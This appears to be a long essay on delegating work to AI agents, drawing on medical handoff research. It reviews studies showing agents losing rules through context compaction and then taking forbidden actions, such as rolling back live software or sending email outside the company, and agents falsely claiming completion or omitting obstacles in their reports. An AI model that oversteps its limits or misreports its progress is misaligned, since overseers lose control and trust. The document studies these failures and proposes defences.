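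The timing of the handoff also matters. In one task, the agent had to fit curves to measurements with an unfamiliar unit on the horizontal axis. When the small model took over from Sol, the stronger model, 30 percent of the way through Sol's run, it used the wrong unit and failed. When it took over at 45 percent, Sol had already worked out the conversion and checked it, and the small model succeeded.

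Li, Jiang and colleagues concluded from such cases that work is ready for a weaker model once a substantial version exists, a test or inspection has given useful feedback, and the remaining problem is narrow. That version doesn't have to work. In another task, Sol's counterpart GLM-5.3 left a faulty file compressor but had found the cause of the fault, and the small model rewrote the compressor correctly.

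Models are bad at recognizing when they have reached this point. Given a prompt that described the signs, Kimi K3 handed over in none of 113 tasks, GLM-5.3 in six, and Sol in all of them. Li, Jiang and colleagues therefore trained a separate small model to monitor the work and decide when to hand over. Handing over when it signaled cut average costs by 65.9 percent. In 12 of 22 combinations of models and tests, accuracy either improved or fell by less than 5 percent of its original value. The savings are overstated because the researchers counted the small Qwen model as free to run.

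### Fresh eyes

Doctors sometimes defend handoffs by arguing that a new person may notice what the last one missed. The classic evidence concerns relief during surgery, when a colleague takes over from an anaesthetist who needs a break. *The Evidence Base for Optimal Conduct of Handoffs*, a review from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, describes a 1982 study by Cooper and colleagues of more than 1,000 critical incidents, 96 of which were associated with relief. In 28 of those 96, the newcomer's arrival led to the discovery of an error or other shortcoming in care, while the relief itself contributed to the incident in only 10.

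These numbers don't measure how often relief helps, because they include only incidents that came to light. A newcomer can report a wrong dose they discover, but may not realise anything is missing if nobody mentions an allergy. AHRQ PSNet's *Tacit Handover Overt Mishap* notes that the same study also found errors caused by poor handoffs, such as incorrect drugs and doses. It adds that anaesthetists in that era were expected to stay for the whole operation, which led to fatigue. Some of the benefit of relief may therefore come from replacing a tired person, and that part would not carry over to agents.

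Later studies of anaesthetists don't settle whether handovers help or harm patients. *Intraoperative Transitions of Anesthesia Care* found that each handover was associated with an 8 percent higher risk of death or major complications in hospital, and that the experience of the staff made little difference. But this association doesn't show that handovers caused the harm, and the randomized HandiCAP trial found no overall difference in outcomes when care was handed over. Newcomers may catch about as many problems as they cause, or they may rarely do either.

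*Patient handoffs* (Patterson and Wears, 2010) reviews about 400 articles and identifies seven purposes of a handoff. Most of the research treats a handoff as a way of passing on information. Another purpose, called resilience, is to let the receiver hear how the sender is thinking and notice wrong assumptions. That supports passing on the sender's reasoning, whereas the results for Opus and Sol suggest leaving it out.

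The two are easier to reconcile if the benefit of fresh eyes depends on the receiver treating the reasoning as someone else's. A doctor who hears a colleague explain a diagnosis knows the colleague may be wrong and can ask why. Opus couldn't ask Haiku anything, and it received Haiku's messages as if they were its own, like a night doctor who finds the day's notes in their own handwriting.

There is some evidence that a weaker model can improve on a stronger one's work. On one of the tests in *AgentBaton*, Claude Opus 5 alone solved 67.3 percent of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Luna alone solved 60.2 percent. When Opus started the work and Luna finished it, they solved 76.1 percent. Luna may have caught errors that Opus had missed. Each task also had a two-hour limit, so switching to a different model before time ran out may have helped. Li, Jiang and colleagues did not test either explanation.

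### What to pass on

A record of earlier work contains the state of the task (what the sender has finished or changed), the evidence (results that anyone can check) and the sender's reasoning about both. No one has tested giving a stronger model the state and evidence without the reasoning. Ganz and colleagues removed the whole record except what was visible in the files.

The study did find, however, that a weaker model's evidence can be useful to a stronger one. On 200 difficult web-search questions, Sol continued from Luna's full record and recovered 96 percent of the gap, compared with 36 percent in software repair. Luna's search results are still true when Sol reads them, while a mistaken idea about a fault can mislead Sol. The handoff still cost more than starting Sol from scratch, so the benefit was small.

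Together, the results support a rough rule. A weaker model finishing a stronger one's work should receive the full record, including the reasoning. A stronger model taking over stuck work should receive the state and the evidence, with the reasoning in a log it can open later. When the two models are about equally capable, the full record is a good default if it fits, as long as the prompt includes an instruction to check it.

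A receiver of any ability needs the original briefing and every later correction. Ganz and colleagues always kept the original task, even when they dropped the whole record. In the migration, keeping the original task would not be enough if the software passed on the first version of the briefing, because the warning about deleting customers came later, after the agent's restatement.

The engineer on call could give the stronger model a note like this:

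| Field | Content |
| :- | :- |
| Limits | The current briefing, word for word, including the legal hold and the warning about customers |
| Finished | Twenty tables, listed by name. Don't copy them again, because nineteen of the originals are now empty. |
| Unfinished | Payments, refunds and shipments have failed the comparison. Their originals are intact. Seventeen other tables, including complaints, are untouched. |
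| Evidence | In all three failed tables, only the columns containing times differ. The comparison results are in the log. |
| Not checked | Whether the times are wrong in the copies or only look different in the comparison |
| Earlier reasoning | In the log. Form your own view of the cause before you read it. |

The first agent's diagnosis is that the new database dropped the time zones, and it has started writing a program to restore them. A stronger model that looks for the cause independently can probably find this one from the differing columns within minutes if the diagnosis is right. If it is wrong, the model avoids spending Saturday afternoon on the first agent's mistake. Nobody has tested whether an agent will form its own view before reading the log, so the engineer may prefer to withhold the log until the stronger model has proposed a cause.

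The unfinished program raises the same problem, because it contains the first agent's theory even if the note leaves it out. The engineer can move the program out of the working folder along with the log. The twenty finished copies have to stay because the company no longer has most of the originals.

### Who should write the note

Fullington argues that whoever has the context should write the note, and that such notes "beat any automated summary". This is plausible in a hospital, because a day doctor knows a lot that never gets into the chart. But an agent's record contains nearly all of its conversation and commands, and another model can read all of it.

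Ganz and colleagues tested the claim by having either the outgoing or the incoming model summarize the record. With the Claude models, the outgoing model's summary led to more solved tasks, by 2.2 percentage points when Opus took over and 3.0 when Haiku did. Even Opus did better with Haiku's summary of Haiku's work than with its own. With the GPT models, it made no measurable difference which model wrote the summary, so Ganz and colleagues don't treat the Claude result as a general finding.

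Cost is a stronger reason to have the outgoing model write the summary when the receiving model is more expensive. Handoffs from Haiku to Opus cost $0.75 per task with Haiku's summary and $0.98 with Opus's. Handoffs from Luna to Sol cost $0.27 with Luna's summary and $0.43 with Sol's. This is presumably because the expensive model has to read the whole record to summarize it, while the cheaper one has already processed it. When the expensive model handed off to the cheaper one, cost hardly depended on which model wrote the summary.

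A third model can also write a useful note. In Li, Maeda and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 did the earlier work and GPT-4.1 wrote the structured notes for all six receivers. These notes beat the latest messages on most measures. Nobody compared them with notes by GPT-5, which might have been better.

Writing notes may help an agent that later uses them. When Zhang and colleagues' agents worked without step-by-step reasoning, they did better with a list they kept themselves than with an accurate checklist from software. On another test, where the agent had to recognise when to act, the software's checklist worked better. These agents were tracking their own work, so the experiment doesn't show that a receiver should write the handoff note. Ganz and colleagues found no advantage for receivers who did.

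Ordinary software is the best way to fill in some fields of a handoff note. In KC and Budathoki's structured notes, a program filled in the changed files, the latest test command and its result from the log, and a model wrote the parts that required judgment, such as remaining doubts. A program can likewise list the finished tables. It can also copy the limits exactly, which matters because models often weaken a blocker when they paraphrase it. The outgoing agent can then add what it has not checked.

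None of these authors can supply information that is missing from the record. Suppose the engineer on call remembers that a colleague changed the new database's time settings on Friday afternoon. That change could explain all three failed tables, but neither model can know about it. Fullington's rule then applies to the engineer, who has to add a line about the change before the second agent starts.

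## Keeping instructions intact during long runs

When the migration changed hands on Saturday, the engineer on call could copy the limits into the handoff note. Information is harder to preserve over many handoffs, because nobody can pass on what they never received. If each nurse in a chain passes on 80 percent of what they heard, only about a third of the facts remain after five handoffs (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

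Pothier and colleagues passed the details of 12 fictional patients through five simulated nursing handoffs in a row. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Patient Safety and Quality* (2008) reports the results for three handoff methods.

| Method | Facts that survived | False details added |
| :- | -: | :- |
| Speech alone | 0–26% | Yes |
| Speech, with the nurses taking notes | 31–58% | No |
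| Speech, with a printed sheet about the patients | 96–100% | No |

In two rounds of spoken handoffs, not a single fact survived.

The study was small, and the ranges are so wide that the exact percentages are uncertain. The patients were also fictional, so the sheet presumably never went out of date, but on a real ward it soon would. The sheet probably worked so well because it passed from one nurse to the next unchanged, while nurses who took notes had to decide at each handoff what to write down.

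### An agent's handoff to itself

An agent that works for a long time goes through a similar chain on its own, because each compaction is in effect a handoff from the agent to itself. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, describe the usual procedure:

1. The conversation reaches a set size, typically 90 to 95 percent of the context window.
2. The software asks the model to summarize the work so far.
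3. The software discards the conversation and starts a new one with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue.
4. When the new conversation fills up, the model summarizes that one too. Its only record of the earlier work is the previous summary.

Like the nurses who took notes, the model chooses each time what to write down. If it leaves something out, the next summary can't restore it, and after step 3 the agent can't consult an earlier version of itself.

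The model writes the summary so that the work can continue, and most rules aren't needed for that. Salle and colleagues suggest that an agent doesn't necessarily need its rules to continue, "only to continue correctly". Suppose the migration agent is copying the suppliers table when its context window fills up. It needs to know which tables it has finished, how to run the comparison and where the log is. The legal hold doesn't affect the suppliers table or most of the tables after it.

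Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Missing Boundary* that people naturally describe progress in positive terms, such as what they have finished and what remains. A limit usually concerns something that must not happen, so a summary can omit it and still read like a complete account of the work.

An agent can also recover lost facts about its progress more easily than lost rules. If it forgets which tables it has copied, it can query both databases, but the legal hold is recorded only in the briefing.

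### Steady scores and missing rules

Salle and colleagues gave four models three kinds of long tasks: reproducing machine learning papers, rebuilding a program without its source code, and training a small language model. They set the software to compact the conversation when it reached a given size, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the smallest size, the software compacted the two GPT models' conversations an average of 15 and 28 times per run, compared with only once or twice at the largest.

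Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens, scored about the same regardless of the context size at which they compacted. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 on reproducing papers when it compacted earliest and about 0.60 when it compacted at 260,000 tokens or later. The fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rarely filled enough of its window to trigger compaction. The experiment included only a few tasks of each kind and two runs per setting, so it could have missed small effects.

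These scores measured whether the agents did the job, not whether they retained the rules. The program-rebuilding tasks came with three rules against cheating: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original version. Another model checked which rules each summary still contained. The summary instructions explicitly called for constraints that should persist, but on average 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth.

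| Model | Rules missing from an average summary | Summaries missing at least one | Summaries missing all three |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 of 3 | 99% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 of 3 | 90% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 of 3 | 43% | 0% |

The rise from the first summary to the thirtieth probably overstates how fast a single agent loses its rules. Both GPT models left out more rules than Claude Opus 4.6 and, at the three smallest sizes, compacted more often, so they probably wrote a larger share of the late summaries than of the early ones. One of the researchers checked 110 summaries by hand and mostly agreed with the grading model's judgments. Where they differed, the model had usually counted a missing rule as present, so the true losses may be slightly larger.

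Salle and colleagues also examined 44 sessions in which real users worked with a coding agent. The users had given 269 instructions that still applied when the software compacted the conversation, and the next summary kept 81 percent of them. The losses were very uneven. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of instruction | Example | Missing from the next summary |
| :- | :- | -: |
| What to build | "Add a column for the sales region." | 6.2% |
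| How to work | "Compare every value before you delete anything." | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | "Don't touch the complaints table." | 36.8% |

Agents therefore lost instructions of the last two kinds about six times as often as statements of what to build. A second model from another company judged the same summaries more strictly and counted 24.5 percent of all instructions as lost, but found the same gap between the categories. Salle and colleagues cite a study by Wang and colleagues in which only about 17 percent of instructions such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" survived. That study mostly used models that anyone can download and simulated compaction by cutting conversations off at 100,000 tokens.

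A missing rule does harm only if the agent then breaks it. Between one summary and the next, agents in the program-rebuilding tasks broke 0.6 percent of the rules missing from the earlier summary and 0.3 percent of the rules it still contained. In the user sessions, agents broke 29 percent of the lost instructions that came up again and 19 percent of the surviving ones. Chance could explain both differences. Half of the lost instructions never became relevant again, and most of the Claude Opus 4.6 runs that broke a rule did so before the first compaction.

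Salle and colleagues then rescored the runs, giving zero to any run that broke a rule. Ordinary scores stayed level however often the agent compacted, but the new scores fell to 0.28 below the task average in runs with 32 or more compactions. Longer runs also give an agent more time to break a rule, so this doesn't prove that compaction caused the drop. It does show that a score based only on finished work can miss broken rules.

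### When someone asks for the forbidden action

Losing a rule about the internet may not matter if the agent has no need to go online. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured the effect of compaction on rules that do matter by following each compaction with a request that the rule forbade. In one scenario, a company allows its agent to send email only to internal addresses. The agent works on other things for a while, the software compacts the conversation, and someone then asks the agent to send a contract to an outside lawyer.

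Chen ran nine such scenarios three times each with seven models. When the whole conversation was in context, no agent broke the rule. After one compaction, agents broke it in 30 percent of runs. Agents that had never received the rule took the forbidden action in 47 percent of runs, so a single compaction undid nearly two thirds of the rule's effect. Violation rates ranged from zero for GLM-5.1 to 59 percent for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5.

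In 81 of the compacted runs, Chen had three other models judge whether the rule was still in the summary, and took the majority verdict. Agents never broke the rule in the 18 runs where it had survived, but they broke it in 40 percent of the other 63. The scenarios whose rules survived might also have been the easiest to obey, so Chen tested GLM-5.1 with a summary that left out the rule. It broke the rule in 60 percent of runs, and in none when Chen added the rule back to the same summary.

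The model that wrote the summary affected rule-breaking more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7 percent of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53 percent when it worked from DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's rate fell from 93 percent to 13 percent when it worked from GLM's. Each combination had only 15 runs, but the differences are large enough to justify caution about software that uses a cheaper model to write the summaries.

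Compaction most affected rules that a model could not have guessed. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for a company's own policies, such as a spending limit, and by 6 points for general safety rules, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. The legal hold belongs with the company policies. A model might hesitate to delete a production database on its own initiative, but here the engineer has ordered it to delete dozens of tables, and only the hold tells it to keep one of them.

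The 30 percent figure probably overstates the effect of one ordinary compaction, because Chen asked for very short summaries. In a separate test, 88 percent of rules survived with a 300-word limit, compared with 23 percent with a 15-word limit. But longer summaries may only delay the loss during a long run. When Chen compacted the same conversations repeatedly, violations reached 78 percent after four rounds.

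### Putting the rule back

If agents break rules after compaction because the summary omits those rules, compaction should be harmless when the summary keeps them. Ying and colleagues tested this by giving five models four kinds of office and technical tasks and making a forbidden action available partway through. The agents kept the full conversation in 100 runs, received a summary that included the rules in another 100, and received a summary that omitted the rules in a further 100. They took the forbidden action in 87 percent of the runs where the summary omitted the rules and in none of the others.

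In one task, an agent had to plan how to return a company's live software to an earlier version after a faulty update. It was not allowed to carry out the plan, and it had to wait for the person in charge of the release if a preliminary test failed, which it did. The agent switched the live software to the earlier version when the summary contained only the goal, the failed test and the availability of that version, but the same model asked for permission when the summary also contained the rules.

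The researchers removed the rules on purpose, so the 87 percent figure shows what may happen after rules are lost, not how often agents lose them. They also chose tasks in which violations had been common. Another of their tasks resembles the migration more closely because it concerned permanently deleting old records. In that task, agents without the rules took the forbidden action in only 7 of 25 runs.

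Chen tested a remedy that doesn't depend on a good summary. The software kept the rule in a protected place and added it word for word to the new conversation after every compaction. Violations fell to zero for all seven models. The rule used about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token conversation.

Seeing a rule constantly could make an agent refuse too much. Chen tested this with requests that the rules allowed, such as a purchase below the spending limit. Agents completed 99 percent of them when the software re-inserted the rule, compared with 90 percent when the rule was only in the full conversation. They also committed no violations when the relevant rule was one of 16 re-inserted rules.

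The remedy works only for rules that someone has put into words. It can't preserve an understanding that the agent and the engineer reached over several messages unless one of them states it explicitly.

### Where to keep the limits

A rule is safest in text that compaction leaves unchanged. In Chen's tests, compaction caused no additional violations when the rule was in a system message, which the software preserved. Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the rule was a user's instruction, 45 when it came from the agent's saved memory, and 33 when it came from a tool. Saving a rule in a file is therefore not enough if the agent reads the file once and the software later summarizes what it read. Before relying on a standing context file, the engineer needs to know whether the software reloads it after each compaction.

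Microsoft's Agent Framework preserves system messages, but a component of AutoGen, an older Microsoft product, drops the oldest messages. The agent broke the rule in all 20 of Chen's runs with that component. Software that always keeps the first message did well in Chen's scenarios because the rule came first. In the migration, keeping the first message would preserve the original briefing but not the later warning about customers, so corrections also have to go into the protected text.

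Salle and colleagues saved the whole conversation in a file and included the file's location in the summary so the agent could look things up. This didn't improve scores for any model and may have lowered them for GPT-5.3-Codex. They did not test whether it helped agents keep to their rules, but an agent that has lost a rule has no particular reason to look for it, so the software has to restore the rules without waiting for the agent to ask.

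The agent must also be unable to edit the protected text, or it may paraphrase the limits and weaken them, as in Sun and colleagues' experiment. The engineer can copy in the four-line version of the legal hold and the warning about customers, which together are fewer than 150 words. Minor preferences can stay in the ordinary briefing.

In another of Ying and colleagues' experiments, even agents that still had their full instructions took a forbidden action in 9 percent of the 300 runs that offered one. It therefore makes sense to have the agent re-read the limits right before any step it can't undo. None of the compaction studies tested this, but Sun and colleagues sharply reduced forbidden actions by making an agent check for authorization before it acted.

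An instruction to re-read the limits can itself be lost in a summary, so the engineer can put it in the protected text or build the reminder into the tool. For example, the agent could be able to delete tables only through a small program that first displays the current limits and prompts the agent to name the line that permits the deletion. The reminder would then appear before every deletion, even if the agent no longer had the original instruction.

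The engineer can also avoid some compactions. Most of the tables don't depend on one another, so the software could start a fresh session for every five tables and give each session the complete briefing. This works less well for jobs like a difficult software repair, where the agent needs to remember what it tried hours ago.

### The legal hold over the weekend

Suppose the stronger model that took over on Saturday solves the problem with the time columns and works through the remaining tables. It can still delete rows from any original table, and its context window fills up twice. The table below shows how the job goes when the limits are only in the conversation, and how it goes when software re-inserts them.

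| Time | Limits only in the conversation | Limits re-inserted word for word |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Saturday, 9 p.m. | First summary: "Complaints skipped for now, legal question open. Customers copied and checked, original not deleted." | The same summary, followed by the limits |
| Sunday, 4 a.m. | Second summary: "38 tables finished. Complaints and customers are still on the old server." | The same summary, followed by the limits |
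| Sunday, 5 a.m. | The agent treats both tables as unfinished work. It starts with customers, which only needs deleting. | The agent sees why both tables are still there and leaves them alone. |
| Monday, 8 a.m. | The complaints are gone, and nobody has a copy. | The engineer finds both originals intact and a report that explains why. |

Everything in the second summary is true. An agent that checks it against the old server will find exactly two tables with data in them, which seems to confirm that it has two left to empty. The agent left that data in place on Saturday because of the rule, but the summary omits the rule, so the tables look like unfinished work.

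The agent in the first version deletes only the customers, but the old database then deletes their complaints too. Someone who checked the agent's messages on Sunday might not notice anything wrong. Ying and colleagues found that agents that had lost a rule kept reporting confidently. One said a software release was on hold, then published it in the next step.

Re-inserting the limits would have protected the complaints even though both summaries were poor. Removing the agent's permission to delete from the customers table would be a second safeguard in case the agent still didn't receive the limits.

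## Delegation tools, reports back and tests of a briefing

Software that re-inserts the limits after each compaction can preserve only what the engineer wrote down on Friday. Other software could help the engineer write the briefing, follow the work and check it on Monday. Hospitals have decades of experience with similar software, because they moved many of their sign-outs from index cards to computers.

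### Handoffs built into hospital software

In *Information Transfer*, Murff and Bates describe an early test at a Boston teaching hospital, published by Petersen and colleagues in 1998. An earlier study had found that the odds of a preventable injury were about six times as high under a covering doctor as under the patient's regular one. The program tested there let doctors use any computer in the hospital to see each patient's summary, problem list, recent laboratory results, allergies, resuscitation status and to-do list.

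The share of patients harmed by their medical care fell from 3.94 to 2.38 percent. Preventable harm fell from 1.72 to 1.23 percent, which could be due to chance. The extra risk under covering doctors also seemed to shrink, with an odds ratio of 5.2 before the change and 1.5 after it, but the confidence interval for the second figure runs from 0.2 to 9.0, so it may not have shrunk at all.

The counts are also doubtful, because the doctors reported the events themselves. The researchers reviewed a random sample of 250 charts and found eight preventable events that nobody had reported. That is 3.2 percent of the charts, about twice the recorded rate, so the doctors may have reported only about a third of the preventable events.

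Brigham and Women's Hospital, also in Boston, introduced a web-based handoff tool in 2013. According to *Need to improve your handoffs?* (Today's Hospitalist, 2017), it copied allergies, medications, laboratory values and resuscitation status from the patient's record. Doctors typed in what the record couldn't supply, such as contingency plans. Stephanie Mueller and colleagues surveyed doctors at the end of their shifts and identified 77 errors before the tool was introduced and 45 afterward. Errors due to communication failures fell by 62 percent.

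*Web-based handoff tool and education may reduce medical errors*, from Becker's ASC, gives overall rates of 3.56 errors per 100 patient-days in the first period, 1.76 in the second, and 0.93 in a later period at the same time of year as the first. The later period is the fairer comparison with the first, because residents gain experience during the year.

However, the hospital had also trained its staff in the tool and in I-PASS. Soon afterwards, it assigned doctors to particular wards and gave the day and evening shifts an overlapping hour. In KFF Health News' *Web Tool Reduced Medical Missteps During Hospital-Shift Changes*, Mueller describes the tool and the training as "all merged", so, as in the I-PASS trials, the effects of the individual parts can't be separated.

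Software is good at copying facts. *Improving Accuracy of Handoff by Implementing an Electronic Health Record–generated Tool* reports that when a neonatal intensive care unit used its record system to generate the handoff sheet, patient details and medication lists became more accurate and the time a handoff took did not change. *Implementation of a PEWS-integrated electronic SBAR handover model for pediatric inpatients* reports that the time nurses took to write a report fell from 4.5 minutes to 2.1, and the share of handovers with an error fell from 18 to 7 percent.

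Copying everything works less well. *For Residents, by Residents* describes a hospital whose automated tool included vital signs, diet, medications and laboratory results but left out the doctors' assessment and plan. The night team got packets of 40 to 60 pages, and few residents took to the tool.

### How quickly a copy goes out of date

Rosenbluth, Jacolbia and colleagues (2015), in *Half-life of a printed handoff document*, reviewed the orders that clinicians wrote for 100 adult patients over 24 hours. For each patient, they looked for the first order that would change the medications, diet, resuscitation status or location on a sheet printed at the start of the shift. Half the patients had such an order within 6 hours at night and within 3.3 hours by day.

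After a 12-hour night, 59 percent of patients had a relevant order, so a doctor covering 20 patients could expect outdated information on about 12 of them by morning. The word "half-life" is slightly misleading, because 75 percent of sheets would be wrong by then if they went out of date the way radioactive atoms decay.

Nine in ten of the orders concerned medications, and many of the changes may have been harmless. Rosenbluth and colleagues did not measure harm, and they studied a single day at one hospital. But changes to resuscitation status are dangerous to miss, and they were more common at night than by day. The researchers advise doctors to check the electronic record before making any decision that depends on a fact such as resuscitation status.

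A delegation tool can avoid some stale copies by running a query when the agent starts work, for example to list the tables. Text typed by a person is harder to refresh because no program can detect when it stopped being true. A form that copies last month's limits into this month's job saves typing, but it should at least show who wrote each line and when.

### Fields, approvals and alerts

A delegation interface is the form, screen or tool through which a person assigns a task to an agent and tracks its progress. If the interface is a single empty text box, the engineer has to remember the legal hold unprompted. A required field headed "What must the agent leave alone?" would give the engineer another chance to remember it, although someone in a hurry could type "nothing" out of habit.

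Too many required fields would make that habit more likely, and the doctors in Kapuria and colleagues' pilot often skipped their template altogether, so it seems sensible to require only the limits, the person who can lift them and a number to call. Software can fill in facts it already has, such as which tables the agent's credentials let it delete.

Some interfaces also make the agent wait until a person approves its plan. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off that Zhou and colleagues identified. Frequent requests for confirmation interrupt the work, but checking only at the end lets errors build up until they are hard to repair. In practice, people seem to check late. Wu and colleagues cite research by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which developers seldom watched their coding agents in real time and mostly reviewed the work afterwards.

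For the migration, one approval before the first deletion would probably be more useful than forty approvals of individual copies. The approval screen should also show the plan's effects, since the agent's description may omit some. The old database can list which deletions trigger others, so ordinary software could display "Deleting customers also deletes complaints" next to the button, even if the agent left that link out of its assumptions.

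A click on "Approve" is weak evidence that the engineer has understood the plan. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, argue that receiving an explanation, finding it clear or feeling confident doesn't establish that a person understands it. One of the designs they propose includes a "tested handover". They illustrate their approach with two hypothetical cases, so it has not yet been shown to work with real users.

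A simple version for the migration would require the engineer to type the names of the tables that will still have data on the old server on Monday. An engineer who enters only "complaints" has missed the customers table. This is a read-back with the person as the receiver. It takes a few seconds but would be tiresome for routine jobs, so it could be reserved for plans that destroy something.

Once the engineer has left, the interface needs a list for questions that can wait and an alarm for urgent problems. A question about a date format can stay on the list until Monday, but three failed comparisons in a row justify a phone call at three in the morning. Software can trigger the call directly from the comparison results, so the alarm works even if the agent misjudges how the job is going.

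### What agents report about their own progress

Agents often misjudge their own progress, or at least misreport it. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, gave agents simulated customer-service cases and required them to end every message with one of four tags: still gathering information, ready to act, partly done, or completed. The researchers worked out the correct tag from the state of the simulated system before looking at the agent's answer.

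Of the eleven models that ran the full set of telecom cases, seven added a tag nearly every time and four rarely did. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 chose the right tag at least 90 percent of the time before they had changed anything, and 87 to 89 percent of the time after finishing. In between, they were right only 6 to 12 percent of the time. Most of the wrong mid-task tags named a stage the agent had already left, so a person following along would have thought nothing had changed yet.

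GPT-6 Astra put its tags in the wrong format. When Wang and colleagues ignored the formatting errors, the tags were right every time in the middle of a task but only 48 percent of the time after completion, when every error understated the model's progress. Understatement is mostly a nuisance, although someone who believes it may order the same work twice.

A false claim of completion is more dangerous. In one run, the agent declared the task done when a customer's connection had reached only 27.5 of the required minimum of 200 megabits per second. In a separate set of scripted tasks, Wang and colleagues withdrew a tool that the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. False claims of completion rose from 6.2 to 64.4 percent, although the task was as unfinished as before. They made both changes together, so it isn't clear which one caused the increase.

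The migration agent is in much the same position, because it can't touch the complaints table, which the legal department has to deal with. The agent may well report on Monday that the migration is complete. Someone who reads that could reasonably switch off and wipe the old server, destroying the evidence the agent had protected all weekend.

Reminding agents to report their status raised compliance by 9 percentage points at most, but compliance with a requirement that applied only to the final reply was 99 percent. Status reports may also interfere with the work. In full runs of the scripted tasks, the completion rate was 13 percentage points lower for agents that had to mark their progress than for those that didn't, although the two setups also differed in other ways. One thorough report at the end, with alarms triggered by the log in the meantime, therefore looks better than regular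 status reports.

A final report can arrive on time and still leave out the most important part. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex. The engineer can try the same remedy by asking the agent to list every obstacle it met or worked around, or to write "none" if there were none.

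### Combining the log with the sender's account

A log doesn't record the sender's reasons for acting, and the sender's own account may contain mistakes. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could combine the two when the sender is a person. Thirteen students played a computer game in which they fetched items and carried messages for five patients in different rooms. They had ten minutes, with a distracting memory puzzle in the middle, and then five minutes to write a report for whoever would continue. The game logged their movements and deliveries but not their conversations, so the log omitted much of what the patients had asked for.

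The researchers' program worked in four steps:

1. It turned the log and the student's report into two lists of facts.
2. It matched the lists and marked each fact as confirmed, found in one source only, or contradicted.
3. It removed facts that later events had overtaken. "Lily needs medicine" disappeared once Lily had received it.
4. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote a new report from the remaining facts.

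For comparison, the same model wrote a report directly from the log and the student's text. Bishop and colleagues then estimated how much searching each report would save the next player and how much effort its false statements would waste.

The students' own reports would have saved a median of 159 units of effort and wasted 136, while the program's reports would have saved 549 and wasted 46. The direct summaries would have saved about as much as the program's reports but wasted 180, because the model repeated the students' errors and added some of its own.

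Reports based on the log alone saved less effort but typically contained no false statements. The researchers also calculated a combined score that counts effort wasted on a false statement three times as heavily as effort that a report fails to save. The log alone scored better than the program that combined both sources. Whether the sender's account improves a report therefore depends partly on how much damage a false statement would do.

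The program's advantage over a direct summary also disappeared with a stronger model. GPT-5.6 Terra, given both sources in a single prompt, saved the most effort and wasted no more. Bishop and colleagues still describe this question as untested in their discussion, although their results include the test. A company with a current model may not need the four steps, except perhaps to record where each fact came from.

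No second player used any of the reports, so the scores are estimates of how helpful the reports would be. On average, 35 percent of the clauses in the students' reports were advice, warnings or other lessons from experience, such as where to look first, and the scores don't count these. Bishop and colleagues recommend that software reconstruct the state of the task and preserve the sender's other remarks word for word, marked as unverified.

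As with Saturday's handoff note, a program can fill in the facts of Monday's report from the log, and the agent can explain why two tables are still on the old server.

### Taking the work back

The engineer then has to judge whether the work is good. Wu and colleagues had 20 regular users of AI agents judge finished office tasks, such as screening CVs and sorting customer reviews. In some sessions, participants had the prompt, the agent's list of steps and the results. In others, they could also open a diagram of everything the agent had done and inspect the input and output of each step. Every task contained an error, made by either the agent or the prompt's writer.

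Participants reached the right verdict in 7 of 23 sessions without the diagram and in 15 of 23 with it. The diagram was most useful when the error changed the route that information took. One prompt mixed up which articles to post in a chat channel and which to save in a spreadsheet. Without the diagram, 1 of 6 participants noticed this, and with it, 5 of 6 did. In another task, the agent read the list of existing reviews but didn't use it to filter out duplicates. None of 5 participants caught that without the diagram, and only 2 of 6 did with it.

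How participants checked was closely related to whether they were right. When they examined only the output, they were right in one of ten sessions. When they compared different sources, such as the prompt and the output, they were right in 17 of 23. One participant saw three CVs in the folder and three entries in the results and assumed that the task had worked, "like when you get your bank statement". An engineer who only counts the tables in the new database on Monday is making the same kind of check.

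Participants in the study chose how to check, so careful people may have been better at both comparing sources and spotting errors. Every task contained an error, so somebody who rejected everything would have got a perfect score. The study therefore can't show whether the diagram also leads people to reject good work.

On Monday, the engineer should compare the agent's report with the briefing, the log and both databases, but most of the originals will be gone by then. The engineer can prepare for this on Friday by having a program calculate a checksum for every table. A checksum is a short code that changes if any value in the table changes. If the complaints table has the same checksum on Monday, the evidence is intact, regardless of what the agent reported. For the other tables, the engineer can use the checksums to check the copies without the originals, provided that the program reads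 both databases' values in the same format.

The engineer can finish with a read-back to the sales manager or the on-call engineer: "The new database is ready, but the old server has to stay on because two tables are still there." The people most likely to switch off the old server then know why they mustn't.

### The completed briefing

With Friday evening's corrections, the briefing for the migration could look like this:

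- **Goal:** Copy 39 of the 40 tables to the new database before sales staff log in at 8 a.m. on Monday. Leave the old server on.
- **Stop:** Don't move, change or delete the complaints table or any other table that contains complaint records. Delete nothing from customers, because that also deletes complaints.
- **Until:** The legal department clears this in writing. Nobody else can, and it is closed until Monday.
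- **Reason:** A lawsuit may need the original records, so a perfect copy isn't enough.
- **Meanwhile:** Copy customers and migrate the other 38 tables. I haven't looked inside them, so report any that you leave out.
- **Each table:** Compare every value and log the result. Delete the original only if all values match and Stop allows it.
- **Failed comparison:** Keep the original and copy once more. If that fails, skip the table. After three failed tables in a row, stop everything and phone the engineer on call.
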